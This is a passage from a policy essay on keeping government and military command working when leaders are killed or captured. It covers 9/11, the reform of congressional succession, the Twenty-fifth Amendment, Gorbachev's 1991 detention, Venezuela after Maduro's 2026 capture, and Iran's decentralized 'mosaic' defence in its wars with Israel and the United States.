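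The confusion on 11 September 2001 was more dangerous. George W. Bush was at a school in Florida when the hijacked aircraft struck New York. He spent most of the day on Air Force One or at air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska, and he later told the 9/11 Commission that his calls to Washington kept cutting out. Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had gone outside to help the injured at the Pentagon and did not join the military's conference call until about half past ten.

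The military chain of command runs from the president to the defence secretary to the commanders, and does not include the vice president. But between 10.10 and 10.15, Cheney told the military that fighters could shoot down a hijacked airliner approaching Washington. Both he and Bush remembered Bush approving this in an earlier call. Investigators found no record of that call made on the day, only of one at 10.18 in which Bush confirmed the order. The airliner, United Airlines Flight 93, had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03 after its passengers fought the hijackers.

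The order reached the air defence centre responsible for the north-east at 10.31, but officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York, partly because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Meanwhile other fighters took off from Andrews, a base just outside the capital, with permission to fire, so for a while pilots over Washington were flying under different rules. The Secret Service had asked for the Andrews fighters outside the military chain of command, and neither Bush nor Cheney knew they were there.

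On both days, the connection between people with authority and people with weapons failed. Nobody in the line of succession died, and a longer line would have made no difference. Alternate sites would not have helped much either. A department that is running within 12 hours may keep pensions and food inspection going, but the decisions about Flight 93 had to be made within minutes.

### Replacing a destroyed Congress

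The House of Representatives has no list of successors, because the Constitution allows only voters to fill a vacant House seat. An attack that killed most of the House could therefore leave the country without a working legislature for months. In most states, governors can appoint replacement senators at once, but five states require an election, according to *Continuity of Congress* (Petersen, 2024), testimony by a specialist at Congress's research service.

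Flight 93 may have been heading for the Capitol. Ornstein points out that it left 45 minutes late, and he believes that an on-time departure would have left hundreds of members dead, badly injured or trapped. The toll might have been lower, because Understanding Congress' *What Happens If Congress Gets Blown Up?* (2026), a podcast with Fortier as its guest, describes only a handful of representatives in the chamber that morning, with most of the others in their offices. But most of Congress does gather for a State of the Union address, so an attack then could cause losses on the scale Ornstein describes.

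Injuries can impede the House more than deaths, because injured members still count when it calculates a quorum, the minimum attendance for doing business. The Constitution requires a majority, which by House practice since 1906 means a majority of the members chosen, sworn and living. If an attack killed 230 of the 435 members, 205 would remain and 103 of them would make a quorum. If it put the same 230 in hospital, the House would still need 218 members but have only 205 able to attend. Neither the House nor the Senate has a procedure for replacing a member who is alive but unconscious.

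In 2005 the House adopted a rule for counting a quorum after a catastrophe. It may hold two long quorum calls, hear a report from its sergeant at arms, and then count a quorum from the members who can attend. Critics think the rule is unconstitutional. It could also give the powers of the whole House to a few members who were away when the catastrophe struck. They could elect a Speaker, who under the 1947 Act could then displace a cabinet secretary acting as president.

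To speed up elections, Congress passed a law after the attacks that requires special elections within 49 days once more than 100 seats are empty. Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026) reports that when federal auditors asked state officials about the law in 2024, a number had never heard of it, and some doubted they could meet the deadline. Other repairs are also partial. The Speaker now gives the House clerk a confidential list of stand-ins, but Petersen notes that nobody knows what would happen if all of them were unavailable. For more than twenty years, the House has approved a standing permission to meet outside Washington at the start of each Congress, but the Senate has not acted on it since 2005.

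The commission wants a constitutional amendment. In its first report, in 2003, it proposed letting Congress provide for temporary appointments once a large number of members were dead or incapacitated. Its later proposal, which Shalala (2022) presented as co-chair in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*, drops the threshold for deaths because it may take days to learn how many members have died. Each member would supply a list of replacements, and one of them would fill the seat after any death, even an ordinary one, until a special election. Replacements for incapacitated members would serve only if the dead and incapacitated together exceeded half of a chamber, and a recovered member could return just by declaring that they were able to serve. The commission would also repeal the 2005 quorum rule.

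If members list their own successors, the political balance should stay roughly where the voters put it. Brian Baird, a former congressman who began working on the problem on the night of the attacks, makes it central to his testimony in *Continuity of Government* (2022) that nobody should be able to change the make-up of the House by killing people. Under the present arrangement, a few deaths in one party could shift the majority in a closely divided House for months.

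The fullest case against temporary appointments to the House came from Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas, in Roll Call's *Continuity Proposal Nothing But a Threat To the Constitution* (2003). He thought the commission exaggerated the danger, since most members are rarely in one place, and that keeping enough of them away from big ceremonies would be a simple precaution. Vacancies after a death lasted 126 days on average, but he expected states to fill seats faster in an emergency. His deeper objection was that every member of the House has always been elected, and that temporary appointees would pass permanent laws. He imagined 235 appointees outvoting most of the 200 surviving elected members to raise taxes and impose martial law. He would have trusted a House of five elected survivors more than one where those five sat with 430 appointees.

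Some of his case has held up better than the rest. The 2022 proposal addresses his complaint that a phrase like "a substantial number" of deaths invites abuse, but it would make unelected members a routine feature of the House, which he would have liked even less. His confidence in fast elections looks weaker after the auditors' findings. And five survivors who happened to miss a speech would represent only five districts, leaving voters in the other 430 unrepresented. It is hard to see why most of the public would prefer that to temporary members named by their own late representatives. Still, having half the House watch the State of the Union from home, as he suggested, would make the worst case much less likely. It would cost almost nothing and needs no amendment.

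Members of Congress made similar proposals before the commission existed, introducing more than thirty amendments on emergency vacancies between the 1940s and 1962, according to a U.S. House hearing record. The Senate passed three in the 1950s and 1960s, but the House never voted on any of them. *Proposing an amendment to the Constitution of the United States* (Kilmer, Wenstrup and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed recent text. Two Democrats and two Republicans sent it to the House judiciary committee in March 2024. Every new member would name at least five people, and the governor would have to pick a successor from that list within ten days of the member's death, as one of the sponsors explained in The Hill.

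By September 2026 Congress had sent no such amendment to the states, and the 1947 Act still had its displacement clause. Baird told Roll Call that members were failing in their duty. J.D. Rackey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, was gentler, telling the paper that many in Congress assume the two parties would pull together in a crisis as they did in 2001. They might, but cooperation among the survivors would not fill the empty seats.

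## Ending the authority of a leader who has been captured alive

Capture, unlike death, does not automatically trigger succession. A captured leader keeps the right to command until someone with the authority declares that it has lapsed. A rule for this is hard to write because anyone who can quickly suspend a captured president can probably also suspend one who is free.

### Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment

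The American states ratified the Twenty-fifth Amendment in 1967, a little over three years after the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Section 3 lets a president temporarily transfer power to the vice president by letter, as several have done before going under anaesthesia. Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not write that letter.

Under Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, currently eight of fifteen, sign a declaration that the president is unable to discharge the powers and duties of the office. They send it to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the vice president immediately becomes acting president. The transfer requires no court ruling, medical opinion or vote in Congress. Congress may pass a law giving the cabinet's role to another body, but it never has.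 Nobody has ever used Section 4. White House lawyers had the papers ready after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, but no one signed them.

A president who disagrees tells the same two congressional leaders in writing that no inability exists, and gets the powers back unless the vice president and a cabinet majority repeat their declaration within four days. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house agree that the president is unable to serve, so with everyone voting, 146 representatives or 34 senators could restore the president. On the usual reading, the vice president keeps the powers during the dispute, which could last up to 27 days (4 + 2 + 21).

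The drafters deliberately left "unable" undefined, and legal writers have long given capture by an enemy as an example. The term would be easy to apply to a president in a foreign cell, but harder to apply to one who seems to be working normally while someone holds the president's family hostage, or while disloyal guards control who comes in and what goes out. The amendment contains nothing about coercion. A president could reasonably be called unable when somebody else is making the decisions, but the vice president and eight secretaries would have to work this out from outside, which might take days.

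The procedure for contesting a declaration could also help a captor. It is meant to protect a healthy president from an ambitious deputy, so it gives great weight to the president's own letter and makes no exception for one written in captivity, which a captor could dictate. Congress would presumably disregard such a letter if the president were in an enemy prison, but if the president's party already distrusted the vice president, 34 senators might side with the president, which would be enough to restore the president's powers.

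Section 4 also requires a vice president, so nobody could start the process if a raid captured both the president and vice president. The Presidential Succession Act passes power to the Speaker when both are unable to serve, but Congress did not set out how to establish that they are unable.

### Gorbachev in Crimea, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a delegation from Moscow arrived at the villa on the Crimean coast where the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday. The KGB, the state security service, had already cut the telephone lines. The visitors, who included Gorbachev's chief of staff, told him to declare a state of emergency or hand his powers to the vice president, Gennady Yanayev. He refused, and they left him under guard. The next morning Yanayev announced that he was taking over because Gorbachev was ill. He governed with a committee that included the prime minister,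 the defence minister and the head of the KGB.

Yanayev had a legal argument, because Article 127-7 of the Soviet constitution passed the president's powers to the vice president if the president could not continue "for whatever reason". The article did not specify who would decide whether this had happened, require medical evidence or give the president a way to object. The claim that Gorbachev was ill was false, but he really was unable to do his job, because Yanayev's allies had detained him.

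The officers who carried Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a launch, lost contact with Moscow when the lines went dead. By most accounts the plotters had them flown back to the capital with the briefcase on 19 August. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who sat on the committee, had a second terminal, and the chief of the general staff had the third. For about three days the lawful president had no part in controlling the Soviet nuclear arsenal and the man claiming his powers had no legal right to them, so nobody was in a position to give officers lawful orders about its use.

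No procedure resolved this. Boris Yeltsin, elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, declared the committee's actions unlawful and demanded an independent medical examination of Gorbachev. Crowds protected Yeltsin's headquarters in Moscow, the troops did not storm it, and the committee abandoned the coup on 21 August. Unlike Atahualpa, Gorbachev had refused to issue orders for his captors, but they already held the ministries and the army and needed only to keep him silent.

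### "Forced absence" in Venezuela

US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas early on 3 January 2026. According to CFR's *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* (2026), a force of 150 aircraft carried out strikes around the capital while soldiers and CIA operatives took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, who were soon on their way to New York. Two days later Maduro pleaded not guilty to drug and weapons charges and told the court that he was still president and a prisoner of war. The United States had already refused to recognise him as president because he had lost the 2024 election and stayed in office.

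Venezuela's constitution distinguishes two kinds of presidential absence, as the constitutional lawyer Hernández (2026), in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro*, explains. In a temporary absence, the vice president fills in automatically for 90 days, and the National Assembly may extend this by another 90. In a permanent absence, the vice president acts while the country elects a new president within 30 days. (In the last two years of a term, the vice president would simply finish it, but Maduro had been in office for only one year of his.)

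The constitution lists death, resignation, removal by the supreme court, certified incapacity, abandonment of office and recall by the voters as causes of a permanent absence, but not capture by a foreign army. Hernández treats the list as exhaustive, so he suggests that the Assembly could have declared that Maduro had abandoned his post, although abandonment is a poor description of capture by commandos. Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) treats the list as open, so imprisonment abroad could count in its own right. Under either interpretation, Venezuelans should have voted within weeks.

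The supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026), expressly left open whether the president's absence was temporary or permanent. Its Constitutional Chamber ruled on the day of the raid, although no one had brought a case. The judges wrote that the constitution did not literally provide for such an event, which they called a "forced absence". They based their authority to rule on Article 335, which makes the court the final interpreter of the constitution. They based the handover on Article 234, which covers temporary absences, and Article 239, which makes filling such absences one of the vice president's duties. They then ordered the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, to exercise all the powers of the presidency in an acting capacity, and described this as an urgent precautionary measure.

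The judges had the ruling sent to the military high command, so Venezuelan officers, unlike Atahualpa's generals, knew within hours whom to obey and had a court order to justify it.

But a "forced absence" has no time limit. The judges were careful not to declare a temporary absence, which would have started the 90-day clock, although Directorio Legislativo's *Maduro's Capture* treats the ruling as if they had. Hernández thinks they meant to escape the constitution's limits, because declaring the absence permanent would have meant admitting that Maduro was gone and holding an election. He also recalls that the same chamber let Maduro stand in for the sick president Hugo Chávez in January 2013 without declaring a vacancy. Hernández is a strong critic of the government, and he overstates his case when he writes that the court bypassed Article 234, since the judges used the article to install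 Rodríguez but did not apply its deadlines. Events over the following months mostly support his account.

### Eleven months of bargaining

Donald Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela and that Rodríguez would work with it. Rodríguez called the raid "barbaric" and a "kidnapping", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Snatches Maduro But Leaves Regime in Charge for Now* (2026). Within days, however, she offered to cooperate. American officials preferred dealing with her because they thought the opposition would struggle to take control from Maduro's loyalists in the armed forces. On 7 January the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced that Washington would oversee the sale of Venezuelan oil indefinitely.

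The governing group stayed in power, though some of its members lost influence. Rodríguez's brother Jorge presided over the National Assembly, and the two moved several of the movement's older figures out of prominent positions. Vladimir Padrino López, who had been defence minister for eleven years, became agriculture minister, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026).

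Rodríguez stayed in office after 3 July, when the constitution's 180-day limit on a temporary absence ran out. Earthquakes had killed more than two thousand people nine days earlier, and she was defending a rescue effort that many survivors called slow. ABC News' *As her 180-day mandate expires, Venezuela's acting leader defends quake response* (2026) also reports that she had pushed through business-friendly oil reforms under American pressure but was in no hurry to restore democracy.

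Later that month two lawyers sued Jorge Rodríguez over the Assembly's failure to declare Maduro's absence permanent, according to Diario Las Américas' *Exigen que Jorge Rodríguez declare falta absoluta de Maduro y convoque elecciones* (2026). The governing party in effect responded by changing Delcy Rodríguez's title. By early August it had stopped calling her the "acting" president, according to Infobae's *El chavismo dejó de identificar a Delcy Rodríguez como “encargada”* (2026), although Washington still called her government interim.

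In August the United States began sponsoring talks between the government and part of the opposition. That month Wright went to Caracas to close a very large oil deal. In September Trump met Rodríguez at the United Nations, for 15 minutes according to Runrun.es' *La reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez asomó la posibilidad de unas elecciones* (2026). They discussed elections but gave no date. Lee (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Rubio meets Venezuelan counterpart as US presses for progress on election preparations*, that the two Venezuelan sides agreed on a plan for electoral reform in October.

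American officials then gave the press a timetable, reported in La Prensa's *La ruta de Estados Unidos para Venezuela* (2026). A commission from both sides would nominate 32 new supreme court judges, and the Assembly would approve them in time for the court to start work in mid-December. A new electoral council would follow, without the power to ban parties or candidates. The presidency would then be declared permanently vacant, and elections would follow within six months, rather than the 30 days that the constitution sets according to Hernández and Caracas Chronicles.

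Rodríguez promised elections but set no date. She argued that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state deeply could lead the process (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). In November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, still expected the new judges by mid-December. Martinez (2026) reported in *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* that no date had been set by 3 December, eleven months after the raid.

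### Did the succession work?

Venezuela's continuity plan arguably worked, if the purpose of such a plan is to prevent paralysis and civil war. A successor held the presidency on the day of the raid, the armed forces accepted her, and within six months she was able to move a powerful defence minister to agriculture and stay in office. Maduro still claimed to be president, but officials had another president to obey. The Incas faced a harder test, because the Americans wanted to put Maduro on trial and did not try to govern through him. It therefore remains unknown whether Venezuelan generals would have refused orders he gave from custody in Brooklyn.

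The counterargument is that the United States got much of what it wanted from the successor. Rubio credited Rodríguez with removing Iranian and Cuban influence and with handing over Alex Saab, a Colombian businessman, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rubio, Venezuela'da yeni Yüksek Mahkeme, yeni Seçim Konseyi ve yeni seçim istediklerini* (2026). American officials were also announcing when Venezuela's supreme court would have new judges. When a foreign government helps set a state's policy, the state has lost some of the independence that continuity planning is supposed to protect, even if it continues to function.

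Still, Washington's influence came more from the threat of another attack, and from sanctions and the licences that exempt particular businesses from them, than from the succession rule. Any successor would have faced the same pressure, even a newly elected one. Rodríguez also did not give way on everything. Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición cierran el tercer ciclo de diálogos en Venezuela* (2026) reported that in October her brother was still defending Venezuelan control of oil revenue against the United States. Unlike the puppet emperors Pizarro chose, Rodríguez already had an office, a party and an army that the Americans had not given her, so she had something to bargain with.

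The court's ruling probably weakened her position in one respect. After July she had no clear constitutional mandate, which must have made American recognition more valuable to her. Leaving the question open suited both sides, since Trump had also dismissed the idea of voting within 30 days. Following the constitution to the letter would at least have given the country an election date to debate, though it might not have produced a freely chosen president, because the electoral authority that had declared Maduro the winner in 2024 would have run the vote.

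The rule kept the state running but did little for its independence, which better drafting could have improved only slightly. To resist a captor's pressure on the successor, a state needs armed forces and allies that can make the captor's next threat less credible.

### Who may declare, how quickly, and against whom

In 1991 the person who declared Gorbachev unable to serve also took his job. Venezuela came close to the same arrangement. Its constitution lets the National Assembly declare a long absence permanent, but acting president Rodríguez's brother ran the Assembly. Even in the American timetable it was unclear who would make the declaration. La Prensa expected Rodríguez herself to make it, while Europa Press's *Rubio ve cerca la creación de un consejo electoral* (2026) said the new electoral council would. Section 4 of the US Twenty-fifth Amendment makes it harder for a successor to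 act alone, since a vice president needs eight department heads to agree. But they are the president's own appointees and could be slow to act against a president who can still telephone them, and an attack could scatter them.

A rule could treat suspending a leader separately from replacing one. Suspension has to be fast, because a captive leader can do great damage in an afternoon. If a foreign power captures the leader, suspension could even be automatic, so that from the moment of capture the leader's orders have no force and the deputy acts instead. Every new leader could sign an instruction saying this on taking office. A commander who refused an order from captivity would then be obeying an earlier order that the leader had given freely. Wrongly suspending a leader for a few hours would usually do little harm, unless the country was at war.

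Such a rule would have helped the Soviet plotters, who could have held Gorbachev in his villa and told the army to ignore him because he was a captive. When a leader is held in his own country, the presumption should therefore be that he keeps his authority. The rule could bar anyone who took part in the detention from succeeding him, and it could end any suspension of his authority unless legislators, judges or doctors from outside the government had seen him in person within, say, 48 hours. Yeltsin improvised a similar check when he demanded a medical examination of Gorbachev. His demand had some force because he had been elected and did not owe his office to the plotters, so it makes sense to have people in that position do the checking.

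This depends on knowing who the captors are, which may be unclear in the first hours. Domestic plotters could make a kidnapping look foreign, or foreign agents could work through the palace guard. A cautious rule would let the deputy keep essential services and defences going during this time but not sign treaties, dismiss judges or replace the high command. Rodríguez, by contrast, received every power of the presidency at once, and nobody could easily take any of them back.

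Returning the powers to a freed leader also needs care. Section 4 allows a president to reclaim them by letter, which a captor can fake or force most easily. Requiring the leader to appear in person before Congress would be safer, perhaps with a day's delay to check that no relatives were still in enemy hands. The two-thirds vote is worth keeping to protect against a disloyal vice president, provided that letters written in captivity do not count.

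Replacement can be slower, but it needs a deadline that the acting leader cannot avoid by doing nothing. Thirty days is very short for a country that has just been bombed, and six months is more realistic. Either deadline would work better if the election became due automatically on a fixed date and postponing it required a vote that included the opposition. In Venezuela, the election period could not begin until somebody declared the vacancy, and the people best placed to declare it were those who would then have to face the voters.

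## Preparing regional forces to fight without central orders

Even a lawful successor cannot command forces that are out of contact. Hours or days may pass between the loss of a capital's leaders and the first order from their replacements, and what regional forces can do in that time depends on the resources and instructions they already have. Quizquiz had troops in Cuzco but no instructions on when to stop waiting for Atahualpa.

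### What a regional command needs

A commander's advance instructions have to identify the enemy, the targets he may attack and the ones he must leave alone. They also have to state what triggers his authority to act, such as a set number of hours without contact, and when that authority ends. Very detailed instructions soon go out of date, but vague ones leave a colonel to decide whether to widen a war.

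A regional commander needs weapons, ammunition, fuel and food within reach, and radios that work when contact with the capital is lost. Intelligence is harder to hand down because satellites usually belong to national agencies. Local scouts can watch a road or a beach, but a unit that has lost contact will aim at a distant airbase using coordinates it received before the war. Each commander also needs deputies who know the instructions and whom the troops will accept, because an enemy who has killed the general staff may target provincial headquarters next.

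Dividing an army's stocks makes them harder to destroy but also harder to use together. In RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a security think tank in New York, expected Iran's scattered units to survive longer but have less effect, because they could not achieve critical mass. Giving officers their own troops, stores and informants is also a political risk, because they can then ignore the central government even when it is functioning normally.

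### Iran's mosaic defence

In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, and Saddam Hussein's highly centralised state collapsed. Neighbouring Iran had reason to expect a similar attack. Its response came largely from Mohammad Ali Jafari, who ran a research centre for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's ruling system and exists alongside the regular army. The Guards adopted his plan for a "mosaic defence" in 2005. RSIS's *The Iran War* also mentions an earlier lesson from the 1980s war with Iraq, when losing an important commander had often paralysed Iranian units for a time.

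Jafari became head of the Guards in 2007, and Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* dates his main reorganisation to September 2008. According to Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine*, written around 2010, the reorganisation created 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and one for each of the 30 provinces Iran then had. If Iran were invaded, the regular army would fight first. The provincial Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia, would then draw the enemy into the cities while small groups left behind the front attacked its supply lines. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026), each unit has its own intelligence, weapons stockpile and command system.

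Iran also reportedly named successors several ranks deep for its important posts, though public evidence for this is thin. When the Guards' commander died in February 2026, his deputy, Ahmad Vahidi, replaced him within a day. Naming deputies in advance may keep a headquarters running through the first week, but it cannot supply a new generation of experienced generals. The new supreme leader did not make six of his senior military appointments until August, when he made them all within 48 hours. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, describes them as closing gaps that the war had left.

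The mosaic has not yet been tested against a land invasion, the threat Jafari designed it for. Both recent wars were mainly exchanges of bombs, missiles and drones, and Iran's ballistic missiles belong to a separate branch of the Guards, the Aerospace Force. The missile force and the mosaic are linked, however. Carvalho and Rego (2026) write in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* that Iran learned early to let units launch without senior approval. Still, much of what commentators called mosaic defence in 2026 was a missile force acting on advance orders rather than provinces fighting alone.

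### June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and set out to kill Iran's senior commanders within two days. The dead included Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the general staff. Iran sent drones but fired no ballistic missiles for eighteen hours. It then launched about 200 overnight, its largest barrage of the war. By 17 June it was firing 37 a day, and in the last two days each wave had one or two missiles. It fired 574 missiles in the twelve days.

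Carvalho and Rego, doctoral researchers at Brazil's army staff college, think the deaths of commanders at several levels left posts vacant and made the salvoes weaker and less coordinated. They accept that the loss of launchers also mattered. Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, thinks it was the main cause. Every launch revealed a launcher's position to Israeli aircraft, and the Israeli army estimated that the number of Iranian launchers fell from 350 to about 100. Cicurel works for JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes close military ties between the United States and Israel.

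The timing partly supports both explanations. Confusion among the leadership is the more likely cause of the eighteen-hour delay, because Israel had not yet destroyed most of the launchers. But a paralysed command could hardly have fired 200 missiles that same night, when many of its generals were already dead. The loss of launchers better explains the later decline in missile fire.

Iranian fire probably did not become less effective either. On 22 June, 10 of 27 missiles got through, Iran's best result of the war. Israel intercepted at least 90 per cent of threatening missiles over the whole war, but only 83 per cent after Iran changed its tactics on 18 June. Cicurel thinks the small waves were partly deliberate, because they kept Israelis in shelters for more of the day and exposed fewer launchers at once.

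### After 28 February 2026

The second war began with a much heavier blow to the leadership. Shortly after nine in the morning on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel struck Tehran while senior officials were in meetings, killing Ali Khamenei, supreme leader for 36 years. The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* reports that the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Guards also died that day. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, climbed out of a collapsed building in Khamenei's compound. He later said that Israel had known about the meetings in advance and that the security gap probably still existed. Iran had spent two decades dispersing its provincial commands, but much of its high command met that morning in places the enemy knew about.

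This time Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel and targets in several Arab states on the first day. *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (Cicurel, 2026) compares the opening days of the two wars.

| Day of war | June 2025, at Israel | 2026, at Israel | 2026, at all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 73 | 428 |
| 2 | 200 | 57 | 170 |
| 3 | 105 | 28 | 186 |
| 4 | 68 | 20 | 108 |
| 5 | 37 | 9 | 42 |

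These figures do not suggest that devolved command was a great success. Iranian fire fell by 90 per cent between the first day and the fifth, a steeper drop than the 82 per cent in 2025. Iran fired 187 missiles at Israel itself in five days, compared with 410 the year before.

The length of Iran's campaign was new. On 6 March Cicurel wrongly predicted that the missile fire would soon run out. By about 10 April, two days after a ceasefire, the total had reached 2,181 ballistic missiles and 5,156 drones, according to JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026). Subtracting the 934 missiles of the first five days leaves about 1,250 over the next five weeks, or roughly 35 a day.

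All these counts are approximate. JINSA had counted 24 missiles partway through 3 March, but its later table gives 108 for that day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the total after four days at "more than" 500 ballistic missiles, while JINSA's table adds up to 892. Both sources show the same broad pattern of a steep fall followed by a long period of lower counts.

### Why Iran could keep firing

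Iran had more warning in 2026 than in June 2025, when the Israeli attack caught its commanders at home or at their desks. The American build-up in the region was visible for weeks. According to The Irish Times' *‘Everything was wrecked’* (2026), Araghchi said that Iran already had a plan, "Code 110", to close the Strait of Hormuz if anyone attacked the supreme leader. (Article 110 of the constitution sets out the leader's powers.) Iran had also told neighbouring governments that it would hit American bases on their territory. A state with a centralised army could have made the same preparations, so the quick response on the first day is only weak evidence for the mosaic.

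The choice of targets explains much of the higher total. Iran fired 355 of the first day's 428 missiles at targets outside Israel. It had an estimated 6,000 to 8,000 short-range missiles that could reach the Gulf states but not Israel, so it couldn't use them in the 2025 war with Israel. Whoever gave the orders, adding Gulf targets was enough to let Iran fire far more missiles than it had in 2025.

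The launchers also seem to have lasted better than expected. Cicurel estimated that Iran had lost 75 per cent of its 400 launchers in the first week. Ten days later the Israeli army said 70 per cent were disabled, so either the first estimate was too high or Iranian crews were getting launchers back into use. Israel counted some launchers as disabled because it had bombed the entrances to their tunnels, which crews can dig out. Araghchi said that Iran had cut the time to reopen a missile base after an attack from 10–15 hours to 35–40 minutes, which would help a great deal if true. Iran can also launch drones without these launchers.

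The case for devolved command rests mainly on evidence from the first three days. Araghchi recalled that he and his colleagues were then "cut off from everything" and trying to find out who was alive. JINSA counted 784 missiles in the same three days. But a foreign minister may lose touch with the government while the missile force's headquarters can still reach its units. Sascha Bruchmann, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told RFE/RL that the barrages implied a command system that still worked. The launches could therefore mean either that central command had survived or that the units no longer needed it.

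By the third week the centre could clearly restrain its forces. On 18 March Donald Trump threatened to destroy Iran's largest gas field if it attacked Qatar again. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) recorded no Iranian attacks on Qatar over the next six days. Drone attacks on Bahrain rose from 2 a day to 36 over the same week, which suggests someone had redirected the fire. Thirty-one commands acting separately on instructions from February would not all have spared Qatar because of a threat made in March.

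CSIS's analysts thought that losing commanders may have contributed to the first sharp drop in Iran's fire, so devolution probably did not fully offset those losses. Devolution may well have let units start shooting at once and continue until a new high command was in place. After that, deep stocks, buried bases, quick repairs and drones probably mattered more. Comparing only two wars cannot separate these causes, because Iran entered the second with better warning, a wider target list and faster repairs, as well as whatever changes it had made to its command arrangements.

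Devolved command also depends on crews doing dangerous work when nobody is checking. In March the Israeli army reported that some missile soldiers were refusing to go to launch sites for fear of air strikes. Israel had an interest in publicising this, but such refusals are plausible in any small unit that has lost contact with its superiors.

### The strikes on Oman

On 1 March Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reported that one struck a building housing foreign workers and injured one of them, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States days earlier, so attacking it made little diplomatic sense.

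When Al Jazeera asked Araghchi about the strikes the same day, he said that what happened in Oman was "not our choice". He said the military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He added that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

Araghchi had good reason to disclaim responsibility, because Iran needed Oman as a mediator and the other Gulf states were furious about the missiles landing on them. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) noted at the time that his remarks could serve as an excuse. Two weeks later he denied that Iran had hit any civilian sites and offered its neighbours a joint investigation, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation* (2026). His account of isolated units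 is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the government had been in touch with them about targets. On the day of the interview, he also boasted online that mosaic defence let Iran decide when and how the war would end, which would be hard to do if the government could not reach its forces.

On the other hand, the excuse was damaging, because a foreign minister who admits that his army is out of contact makes his next ceasefire offer less credible and suggests to his enemies that their strikes worked. His later description of the first three days supports the claim of isolation, although by then he had reason to stay consistent with his earlier account. The US Navy has had access to Duqm since 2019, so an officer with general instructions to attack American bases in the region could have picked the port without wishing to attack Oman. Probably no one in Tehran chose Duqm that morning,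 but the strike was still not an accident, because somebody had written the instructions and had apparently not told the units to avoid attacking Oman, the mediator.

Turkey, a NATO member, then said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport on 5 March. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims. Connell had warned around 2010 that decentralising the Guards might lead to unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf. Planners could reduce this danger by including a list of countries that must not be attacked in the advance instructions, and updating it as diplomacy changes while communications still work.

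### The succession and the rise of the Guards

Under Iran's constitution, a body of clerics called the Assembly of Experts chooses the supreme leader. A council of three officials carries out the leader's duties until the Assembly decides. The Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March, eight days after the killing. Some Iranians objected that a revolution against a monarchy should not produce a hereditary ruler. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) names four men who reportedly pressured the Assembly to choose Mojtaba, in some cases by threatening members and their families. The four include Jafari, who devised mosaic defence, and Vahidi.

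Mojtaba Khamenei was wounded in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public since. He gives no speeches, makes no recordings, and communicates in writing or through deputies (Azizi, 2026, *Tehran Games*). By July even Araghchi had not met him. This makes it harder to run a state that has just lost its leader, because officials who have only received letters from him have little basis for judging whether a new one is genuine.

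Analysts disagree about who governs Iran. The researcher Damon Golriz, quoted in Farhadi (2026), in *Iran*, calls Mojtaba a "purely decorative figure" who provides cover for the Guards. The political analyst Faraj Sarkohi replies that generals running a war do not amount to a military dictatorship while clerical rule remains the foundation of the state. According to RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0*, American intelligence believed Mojtaba was playing a prominent part in war strategy and peace talks. By December Azizi thought Mojtaba was consolidating his power. In August Mojtaba had put Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council, which sets security policy. Mojtaba may be controlling the Guards by promoting the ones he trusts, though current and former Guards still hold most of the important posts.

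Devolved command may have helped the Guards influence the choice of the next leader, since they could go on fighting without one. But they were already rich and politically powerful before the war, and any emergency would have made armed men more important. We can't conclude from this that a country with firm civilian control would lose it by giving regional commanders wartime authority. A state whose army already intervenes in politics has more reason to worry.

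### Getting devolved forces to stop

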